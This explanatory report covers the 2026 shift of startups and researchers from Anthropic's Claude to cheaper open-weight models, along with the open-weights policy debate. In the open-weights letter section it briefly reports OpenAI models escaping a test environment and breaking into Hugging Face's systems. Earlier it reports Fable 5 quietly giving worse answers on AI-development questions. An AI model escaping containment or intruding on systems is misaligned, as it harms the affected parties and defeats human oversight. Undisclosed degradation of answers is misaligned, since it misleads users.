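# The 2026 move by startups and researchers from Anthropic to cheaper open-weight models

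## Anthropic, its business customers and open-weight models

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that startup founders, software executives and AI researchers had come to distrust Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and had moved spending to much cheaper models, many of them Chinese. They objected to Anthropic products that competed with customers, hidden limits in the model Fable 5 and a new rule on keeping customers' data, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026). Anthropic had announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which a US company files before it offers shares to the public. Companies were its biggest customers, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* raised the worry that they would spend less just as investors were being asked to value Anthropic's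 future sales. On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### What Anthropic sells

Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 for a share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This purpose affects its business, because Anthropic cites safety to justify some restrictions that its customers dislike.

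Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code. A software company usually buys that access through an API, an interface that lets its own software send requests to a model. Anthropic bills API customers by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes; a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. The bill therefore depends on the amount of work and hardly at all on the number of users. It can climb fast when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps by reading files, running commands and checking the results. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, points out that one such task can take many calls to the model.

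Individuals and office teams mostly subscribe instead. Claude Pro costs $20 a month and the Max plans $100 or $200, while large organisations can pay a fee per seat plus API rates for usage. The plans include Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic launched in February 2025. A developer describes a bug or a new feature, Claude Code reads the existing code, edits files and runs tests, and the developer reviews the changes. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. A customer can cut its usage-based spending by sending some requests elsewhere, without cancelling anything.

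Companies can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services and pay for it through their existing cloud bill. Anthropic (2026) described Claude as the first frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given time) offered on all three. The cloud companies are free to sell competing models too.

Anthropic's guide for buyers, *Claude models explained*, presents Haiku as the fastest and cheapest class of Claude model, Sonnet as the general-purpose class, and Opus as the class for business tasks that need a lot of reasoning. The Mythos class is above Opus, and Anthropic sells it in two packages, Fable and Mythos. Both contain the same underlying model but differ in safeguards and in who may buy them.

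Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The hidden limits in the Journal's story were separate and affected questions about AI development. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, mostly through a programme named Project Glasswing. Customers of either model had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days.

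API customers had full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Under the launch plan, subscribers could use it at no extra charge only until June 22 and would then need to buy usage credits, because Anthropic was unsure that it had enough computing capacity. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as the latest versions, so the July complaints are about an older model.

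### Closed and open-weight models

Claude is a closed model. Anthropic does not release its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds, so customers can only use it as a service. OpenAI and Google sell their leading models the same way. An open-weight model has weights that others can download, run and modify under a licence. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, such models are cheaper and more flexible because users need not pay for an interface that the maker controls, but the maker has less control over them after release.

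Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, make the leading open-weight models. In late July, ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) compared the prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Fable's. American companies publish weights too. OpenAI released a set in August 2025, but its main products remain closed. Giving away an expensive model can make business sense for a company in Moonshot's position. Other firms can then host it, which could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

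The licences vary, so a company building a product on a model has to read them. In a July 2025 review of that summer's Chinese releases, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that Z.ai used the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen models the Apache 2 licence, both standard and permissive, while Moonshot had released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that did not meet the usual definition of open source.

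An American company can use one of these models without sending data to China. Requests to Moonshot's own API go to Moonshot, but the weights are a file, and once somebody has copied it to a computer in Ohio, the model can run there without sending requests or answers through Moonshot's systems. Willison ran a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (another word for weights) and a GLM model with 106 billion on his laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its file would take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than any laptop's memory.

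Companies without suitable hardware can buy access from an inference provider, which runs models, often open-weight ones, on its own machines. According to Sacra, the American provider Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on US-only servers with zero data retention, meaning it does not store customers' requests and outputs. These terms address where the data goes, but they don't change how Moonshot's training shaped the model's behavior.

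A company with access to the weights can also post-train the model however it chooses, which means training it further on the company's own tasks or data. Customers of a closed model can do this only in the ways its maker offers as a service.

Most American coverage that July attributed the interest in Chinese models to their price. Ruwitch's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) described companies cutting a fast-growing expense, and ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) credited the models' popularity to affordability and efficiency. The claim that customers were also leaving because they distrusted Anthropic is harder to test, because customers may make the same switch for either reason.

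### Customers that are also rivals

Many of these customers are application companies, which sell software built on models they buy from others. They pay for a model nearly every time somebody uses their product, so model prices directly affect their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI software for legal work, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. This means that Harvey's direct cost for each dollar of revenue rose from about 50 cents to $1.50. Its margin turned positive again after it built a model on Kimi K3.

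Application companies have a second reason to be wary of Anthropic, which is that it can compete with them. They usually add an interface, knowledge of a trade, and connections to users' files and systems to the model. Anthropic can add these too, without paying its own API prices. Cursor, which makes a code editor, buys Claude for its users and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code for developers. It has also built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

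Fear that a supplier will become a competitor influences buyers, though it is hard to say how much. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed Fitz Nowlan, a vice president at the software company SmartBear, who was testing Chinese models. Nowlan was attracted by their lower cost, faster responses, and the reduced exposure to an AI lab that might release a competing product. Yet his test for acting was whether the benefits outweighed the costs. If they did, SmartBear could begin model routing, sending each task to the cheapest model judged good enough for it, and some requests would go to an open-weight model.

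Anthropic once depended heavily on two business customers. In August 2025 VentureBeat reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, brought in about $1.2 billion of the $4 billion in revenue that Anthropic had reached earlier that year. That was about 30%, or a little under a quarter of the $5 billion annual pace Anthropic had reached by August. Anthropic also competed with both products through Claude Code, which was already bringing in nearly $400 million a year, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

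VentureBeat's main concern was price. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 at a fraction of what Claude cost, and Cursor and GitHub could have switched easily. Anthropic kept growing over the following months, even if some customers left over price. A likely reason appears in a survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which VentureBeat cited. It found that large companies were putting performance ahead of price and moving to the newest models within weeks, whatever they cost. For price to matter more in 2026, either the bills had to become much larger or the cheap models much better.

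### Anthropic's position in spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI for the first time in a monthly index of which AI companies businesses pay. The index is published by Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, and is based on its customers' payments. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that 34.4% of these customers paid Anthropic that month and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely moved. The index covers more than 50,000 US businesses, according to VentureBeat (2026), but they are all Ramp customers, and it counts how many pay each AI company, regardless of how much they spend. It may also miss firms that buy Claude through a cloud provider.

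On May 28 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's. Its run-rate revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion earlier that month.

Anthropic's customers were not very attached to it, however. In Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched to it from another AI vendor. Anthropic had gained customers because switching was easy, and it could lose them for the same reason. A business that pays two suppliers can also move most of its work from one to the other and still count as a customer of both, so an index like Ramp's would not show the change. Net revenue retention, which is the revenue a company now gets from its customers of a year ago divided by what they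 paid then, would show it better. If those customers paid $10 million last year and pay $8 million now, the figure is 80%, even if all of them are still customers.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, warned alongside the April figures that Claude users had been putting up with outages, usage limits and what many felt were worse answers. He also thought Anthropic's interests conflicted with its customers', because it earns more when they use more tokens and so has a reason to steer them to expensive models when cheaper ones would do. Anthropic does advise buyers to start with its most intelligent generally available model, arguing that a more capable model often needs fewer attempts and less thinking time, so a finished task can cost less even at a higher price per token. Customers can test this on their own work, and the result probably varies by task.

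Some businesses were already trying cheap open models in April, when inference providers that sell access to them were among the fastest-growing vendors on Ramp's platform. Fable 5 came out two months later, so its hidden limits and data rule can't explain those first purchases. Fear of Anthropic as a competitor is harder to rule out, because Claude Code had been on the market for more than a year.

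## What the Wall Street Journal reported and how Anthropic replied

The Journal published three reports within seven weeks on customers using cheaper models. The first two were mostly about money, and the last was the story about distrust. Read in order, they make it clearer which companies had moved work off Claude and the reasons they gave.

### The June report on cheaper models

On June 11, 2026, the Journal reported that a growing number of businesses and startups were choosing cheaper models, including DeepSeek and Z.ai's GLM. *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), a detailed summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes two of these companies. Dan Robinson, the founder of Detail, which makes bug-finding software, had moved about 90% of the company's work from Claude and Google's Gemini to GLM and a custom model. Lindy, which sells AI assistants for email and calendars, had begun testing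 DeepSeek V4 two months earlier. Its founder, Flo Crivello, found it as good as Claude Sonnet at tasks like managing an inbox and drafting emails, at about a tenth of the cost.

Both founders talked about cost. Robinson said that once his company finds a model that works and that its engineers like, it looks for a way to make it affordable. Crivello told Ruwitch that Anthropic had been Lindy's biggest expense, larger than its payroll, and that Lindy had since moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. He also said Lindy could go back if Anthropic cut its prices dramatically, according to Digital Today, so distrust was probably not why it left. The timing also suggests that cost was the reason, because Fable 5 came out only two days before the Journal's report, too late to have prompted Lindy's tests and very probably too late to explain Detail's move.

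OpenAI was under the same pressure, which complaints specific to Anthropic can't explain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at an internal event that cost had suddenly become a big issue, and the Journal had already reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts.

In the June report, executives who used routing tools said they could cut the cost of AI-assisted work by as much as 95%, but only for certain kinds of task. Semafor noted that Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4. Echoing the company's advice to buyers, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Journal that businesses increasingly look at the total cost of finishing a task. The spokesperson added that Anthropic also sells cheaper models.

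This reply has some merit, since researchers put the best closed models about four to six months ahead of open ones on complex tasks. But Fable's price per token is 50 times DeepSeek's, so it would have to use a fiftieth of the tokens to cost the same overall. That is hard to imagine for drafting an email, but more plausible for a difficult programming job that the cheaper model keeps getting wrong, especially if the company counts the time its engineers spend fixing the errors. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, thought most customers' needs were closer to the email example and that they "don't need a model that knows quantum gravity". He expected the room for premium prices to shrink.

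### The "thrift-maxxing" report

By the last weekend of July, a second Journal report was circulating, "Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI", by Angel Au-Yeung, Katherine Bindley and Tina Li. The reporters used "thrift-maxxing" for the new habit of looking for the cheapest model that can do a job. The term plays on "tokenmaxxing", the earlier fashion for using as many tokens as possible.

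Most of the companies in this report were still Anthropic's customers. Many were adding cheaper models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, according to the opening that OODA Loop's *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI* reproduces. The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek* says the American labs are now used only for the parts of a job that justify their price.

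Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, is the least clear-cut case. It ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model under a subscription that cost $200 per employee, until Anthropic stopped allowing subscriptions to power third-party systems of that kind. Its chief executive, David Casem, told the Journal that paying for each use would have cost "like 100 grand per day". Telnyx moved most of the work to cheaper models and kept Fable for planning. It switched because of price, but it faced the higher price because Anthropic had enforced a rule. A customer could reasonably conclude that a closed provider's terms can change faster than a business can adapt, though Casem evidently still trusted Anthropic enough to use its model for planning.

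Marty Kausas, who runs the customer-support company Pylon, said there was "zero loyalty" among buyers. AI vendors were offering incentives to keep them, and Kausas estimated that one had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens that year. If buyers had so little loyalty, a large enough price gap could lead them to switch even if they trusted their vendor as much as before.

This time Anthropic replied that customers could choose between intelligence and price within its own range of models. It had just released Opus 5, which it said came close to Fable 5 on many tasks at half the price. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported open-weight models.

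State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) questions whether switching models solves the cost problem. The average price of a million tokens across the major providers had fallen from roughly $10 to $2.50 in a year, yet companies' spending on AI had risen because agents make many calls to a model for each task. Four times as many calls at a quarter of the price cost the same. Companies still have a reason to switch to a cheaper model, but the savings may not last if they don't also reduce their calls.

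### The backlash report

The third report ran in late July. The subheading of Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026), a reprint dated July 29, lists competitive tactics, guardrails and a lack of support for open-weight models as the causes of the distrust, but not price. 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, summarises the report in detail.

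The first grievance was that Anthropic competed with its partners. In April it had released Claude Design, which some people saw as a direct rival to the software of its partner Figma. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said at an event soon afterwards that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid" in its communications. Konrad (2026), in *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma*, had already reported the remark on April 23, after two people who were in the room confirmed it. Field was answering a question from a Figma board member at a private event. Mike Krieger, who helped lead the Anthropic team behind Claude Design, had resigned from Figma's board three days before the launch.

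Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the note-taking company Notion, said at the same event that the whole industry had learned a lot from the episode and that some companies had perhaps trusted Anthropic too much. Other founders and startup executives, whom the summary doesn't name, described Claude Design as a wake-up call and concluded that Anthropic might build tools to take their customers as well. They said they then turned seriously to cheaper open-weight models, especially those from outside the American frontier labs.

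Fable 5 prompted two more complaints in June. AI researchers objected that it gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user. They considered this anticompetitive and an obstacle to measuring the model's abilities. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, though it kept refusing requests that it flagged as risky. Businesses that handle sensitive data disliked the 30-day storage rule, and some companies feared that Anthropic would train new models on their data and use them to build competing products. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Journal that the limits on answers were meant to stop foreign adversaries from creating serious security risks. The spokesperson also said that employees could not see the stored conversations, that Anthropic had promised not to train on them, and that the storage rule covered only Fable and Mythos.

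Misra criticized Anthropic more harshly in this report than he had in June. He thought it made great products but that its statements about safety did not stand up to scrutiny. He believed Anthropic was frightening the public about AI models, which gave it leverage to obtain regulation that suited it. Mark Suman, chief executive of the AI startup Maple, found it odd that Anthropic objected to distillation after it had, as he put it, distilled the entire internet without paying royalties. Training on web pages is not distillation in the usual sense, since people wrote most of them, but Suman's point was about fairness. Axios relayed a similar criticism and noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

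Kevin Bryan, an associate professor at the University of Toronto who studies innovation, defended Anthropic. He said that worries about releasing the weights of frontier models were real and widely shared. He argued that users would immediately break the safeguards on any openly released model and that nobody could do anything about it afterwards.

The last complaint was about concentrated power. Technologists and policymakers feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would dominate the market. Supporters of open-weight models made this a central theme of a protest in downtown San Francisco on Saturday, July 25. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that offers open-source AI tools, helped organise it. Mahesh Lambe, an AI researcher who took part, accused the frontier labs of hoarding intelligence that ought to be democratised. The protest was small, according to 卜's *不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*,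 a second Chinese summary of the report.

### Who had switched, and for what reason

The two summaries name five critics: Field, Sachs, Misra, Suman and Lambe. Neither summary reports any of them saying they had moved work away from Claude. Field and Sachs were unhappy about how Anthropic had treated a partner, Misra and Suman disputed Anthropic's arguments, and Lambe opposed the power of the frontier labs in general. Robinson, Crivello and Casem did say they had moved work, and all three talked about cost.

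Every statement linking distrust to a decision to switch therefore comes from unnamed founders and executives. The summaries give no count of lost contracts or departed partners, and no estimate of how much spending had moved because of the grievances. A subheading in the second Chinese article states that business customers are leaving faster, but the text beneath it relies on a Reddit post about a supposed US government order to stop using Anthropic's products. That post was not part of the Journal's report.

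This is weak evidence that distrust caused the move, but it shouldn't be dismissed. A founder who still buys Claude and fears that Anthropic will copy their product has good reason to stay anonymous. Cost is also an easier explanation to give a reporter because it offends nobody. But an executive who switched to save money can easily complain about Anthropic's behavior afterwards, which makes a budget decision sound principled.

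Customers who left over price should come back when it falls, as Crivello said Lindy might, while those who left out of distrust should stay away and be willing to pay about as much to another supplier. The unnamed founders' preference for models from outside the American frontier labs fits both a fear of any large lab that might compete with them and a wish to save money, because those models were the cheapest. Based on what the Journal's sources said, cost looks like the main reason for leaving and distrust an additional one, which may have mattered most when companies were choosing where to go next. Axios observed in the same week that large companies kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite the backlash.

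### The open-weights letter

A company can use open-weight models as insurance against problems with its supplier only if they stay legal and new ones keep appearing. In July, both seemed uncertain. On July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

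On July 24 two groups urged Washington to hold back. Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy-software company Proton, warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of startups out of business and give the market to Anthropic. A more prominent group of 25, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Telnyx, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026).

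The signatories argued that open weights let an organisation use an efficient, specialised model for everyday work and pay for a frontier model only when the problem needs one, which matches what the Journal's sources were doing. They said open weights also protect customers from being locked into one provider or losing the knowledge and capabilities they have built up. They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, while accepting that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models needed a targeted legal response.

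On safety, they conceded that developers lose control of a model's weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models that they can study and adapt. They also argued that outsiders cannot always see when a closed model fails. A recent incident gave their argument some support. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment that month and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models blocked the requests for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up behind open models* (2026).

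Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which do, signed over the weekend. The letter had 77 signatories by July 27, according to PPC Land, and the August version has more than 200, including Amazon and Notion but not Figma or Anthropic.

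A signature is weak evidence of distrust in Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed and all sell Claude. Many signatories also had something to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and cloud providers can rent those companies the machines. Signing did not require anyone to publish weights.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and described models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He rejected the proposed ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models because he thought it would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him.

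Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the model's weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights made these risks higher, because safeguards are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so stopping them from using open-weight models would not help.

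Amodei proposed three other measures. The first was to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. The second was to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. The third was to require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

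He agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claim that open weights give customers greater control, which was a notable concession because Anthropic's customers were complaining about how little control they had. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories had argued mostly from cybersecurity, where defenders can repair a flaw much faster, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

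### Whether Anthropic was protecting its revenue

Critics had already offered a simpler explanation for Anthropic's refusal to sign. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, warned that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source". The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* collected these reactions. Together with Misra's criticism, they amount to a charge of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. The critics could point to Anthropic's support for state AI laws and its proposal for a regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, that would screen advanced models before release.

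Anthropic does have a commercial interest at stake. Cheap open-weight models limit what it can charge, and in July it was preparing to sell shares. The White House had also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, so Anthropic could claim it was directly harmed. At least two of Amodei's three measures, those on chips and distillation, would slow the companies undercutting it.

Yet Anthropic's concern about releasing weights predates Kimi K3. Amodei had described the same two dangers six months earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and The Next Web describes his view on released weights as consistent over years. The concern rests on the fact that a developer cannot control weights after release, which the signatories of the industry letter accepted. They disagreed with Amodei about how much damage this could do and how governments should respond.

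Self-interest alone is also a poor explanation of who signed. OpenAI and Google both signed, although they sell closed models too and had the same business reason as Anthropic to refuse. They may simply have wanted the goodwill. Amodei also opposed a ban, the measure that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly. It would have taken the cheapest alternatives away from American businesses, which are among Anthropic's most important customers. He wrote that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" and that this had never been his goal. He said this after three days of public criticism, when supporting a ban would have drawn more, so it is weaker evidence of his motives than it would have been a month earlier. The safety concern is probably sincere, and it is also profitable. The Next Web's writer called Anthropic's position coherent and "extremely convenient".

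The effects of mandatory testing would depend more on its details than on Anthropic's motive for proposing it. If a closed model fails a safety test, its maker can add filters, monitor customers, or limit who gets access. The maker of an open-weight model has fewer options, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading it. A strict test could therefore keep the most capable open-weight models off the market even if no law banned them as a category. Amodei wanted to use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer. The proposal was still uncomfortable for a startup that had adopted Kimi K3 partly to depend less on Anthropic, because Anthropic was asking for rules that could prevent the release of Kimi's next version.

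When Axios asked Anthropic that week to comment on its growing isolation, the company referred to Amodei's post. The argument over regulation continued into August, when Amodei wrote a rare post on X defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and the way it talks about AI risks (Kahn, 2026).

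## Anthropic products that compete with its customers

Anthropic had competed with some of its customers for more than a year before Claude Design, which the founders in the Journal's backlash report described as a wake-up call. Claude Code already competed with Cursor, and Anthropic's legal tools, released in February 2026, do some of the same work as Spellbook's contract-review product. Spellbook is the most relevant case for the question of distrust because it is a named customer that reportedly moved spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. OpenAI also sells closed models.

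### Claude Design and Figma

Figma, which makes a browser-based tool for designing the screens of websites and apps, was both a customer and a partner of Anthropic. Its product Figma Make, which turns design ideas into code, uses Claude. In a case study that Anthropic published, Figma's staff praised the model's speed, accuracy and grasp of what users want, and one engineer said that earlier models were intelligent but "definitely lacked taste". *Figma Faces Competition as Anthropic Launches Claude Design* (Miller, 2026) reports that the companies had worked together on a feature called Code to Canvas only two months before Claude Design came out.

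On April 14, 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, would include design tools that could compete with Figma's main product. Krieger left Figma's board the same day, according to *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma’s board*. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Figma told investors his decision "was not due to any disagreement with Figma" about its operations, policies or practices. He may still have had a conflict of interest, since a director helping another company build a rival product has good reason to leave, even on friendly terms.

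Anthropic launched Claude Design three days later. A user describes a web page, a prototype or a set of slides, and Claude builds a first version, which the user changes by leaving comments, editing text or moving sliders. Claude can also read a company's code and design files and apply its colours, fonts and components to every project. When the design is ready, Claude packages it for Claude Code to build. In its launch post, Anthropic suggested uses that included making interactive prototypes and wireframes (rough screen layouts), both of which people make in Figma.

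According to The Information, as summarised in The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, Anthropic asked Figma and Canva, another design company, to be partners weeks before it launched its own design product. Shortly before release, Anthropic reportedly added so many features that the product competed directly with theirs, and Figma pulled out. If this is right, Field was objecting to what Anthropic had told him as well as to having a new competitor. His phrase "not consistently candid" was pointed in Silicon Valley because OpenAI's board had used almost the same words when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Field was kinder about Krieger, calling him "a great guy", according to Konrad.

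Anthropic presented Claude Design as a tool for designers, who rarely have time to try many ideas, and for founders and marketers with no design training. Anthropic did not mention Figma in the launch post. Canva, which remained a partner, welcomed the launch because users can send a draft from Claude Design to Canva and finish it there. Konrad reported that Anthropic had not expected a quarrel. That is believable if Anthropic thought people would start designs in Claude Design and finish them elsewhere, but the direct link to Claude Code let them skip the other design tool.

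Figma's shares fell 7% on the day Claude Design launched, according to Konigi's *Claude Design has the incumbents scrambling*. Figma was worth about $10 billion at the time, so investors lost roughly $700 million. The company had already lost more than 80% of its peak value before the launch. Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI* puts that peak, reached after Figma listed its shares in 2025, at $56.3 billion.

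The launch of Claude Design did not visibly hurt Figma's sales. Figma later raised its full-year forecast, and its finance chief, Praveer Melwani, said the quarter's growth came from whole organisations adding seats, according to PYMNTS's *After Claude Design Launched, Figma Raised Its Full-Year Outlook*. This is early evidence, because Claude Design was still a research preview and large customers often sign contracts for a year or more.

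Anthropic did not need a special model to enter this market. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas recorded the traffic between his browser and Anthropic's servers. He found a 30,240-character system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), 55 tools, and a second agent that checked the work. He thought a user could get most of the same output from Claude Code with good enough instructions. Any application company that buys Claude could therefore have built something similar, and Anthropic's advantage probably lay in its costs and existing subscribers.

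### Claude Code and Cursor

Anthropic has competed with Cursor for longer than with Figma, so the effects are easier to see. Claude Code passed Cursor and GitHub Copilot in revenue, according to The Decoder. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding startup Amp and has long been an Anthropic customer, said that if one company wins the race to build the best models, it "can push around and stomp their customers". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April that only the companies that make the most powerful models would eventually have access to them, while everyone else would get smaller, distilled ones. Casado has invested in Cursor and sits on its board, so he has a financial interest in the argument.

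Casado's prediction had not come true by June, when API customers got Fable 5 on its first day. But a supplier of closed models could do what he described at any time, and the hidden limits in Fable 5 made the worry more concrete. Developers told The Information that Anthropic might restrict even basic features for AI-powered apps to keep the best technology for its own products.

At a venture-capital event in Massachusetts, somebody asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. He called it "a fair question", because Anthropic both builds models and sells applications, but pointed out that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor", according to Semafor. (Replit is another AI coding company.) He said Anthropic wanted to raise the minimum of what was possible, not to replace markets.

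He was right that Cursor survived. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in August 2026, and that OpenAI planned to withdraw its models from Cursor as a result. But demand for AI coding tools grew so fast that Cursor could have become more valuable even while losing a large share of the market to Claude Code. Cursor had also begun to build its own models, which made it less vulnerable to Anthropic than a company with no alternative.

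### Claude for Legal and Spellbook

By early February 2026 Anthropic had entered the legal market with a plugin that could review contracts in Cowork, its tool for office work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the release as a warning to any vendor whose product is little more than a thin layer of software around somebody else's model. On May 12 Anthropic announced 12 more plugins, more than 20 connections to software that law firms already use, and a link to Microsoft 365 that put Claude inside Word and Outlook, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) concluded that Anthropic wanted to be a major direct provider of legal technology. In October Anthropic added more ready-made tools, which it announced in *Introducing artifacts for legal work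 with Claude* (2026).

Some of the companies with the most to fear from the May launch chose to join it. Harvey, its competitor Legora, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis all took part in some form, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*. A vendor that connects its product to Claude can reach lawyers who already use Claude, but those lawyers may come to see Claude as the main product and the vendor's as an add-on.

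Spellbook sells an add-in for Microsoft Word that finds problems in contracts and proposes edits. It has about 4,000 customers, and its chief executive, Scott Stevenson, at first thought Anthropic's arrival had helped. He told Asplund, in *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*, that Spellbook booked about 200 product demonstrations a week in December and 450 a week two months later. He attributed most of the increase to headlines about Claude's legal tools, saying that lawyers tried Claude and then looked for something more specialised. Spellbook can, for example, chart how the terms of a commercial lease in New York compare with the market norm, and Stevenson thought it would never make sense for Anthropic to build that.

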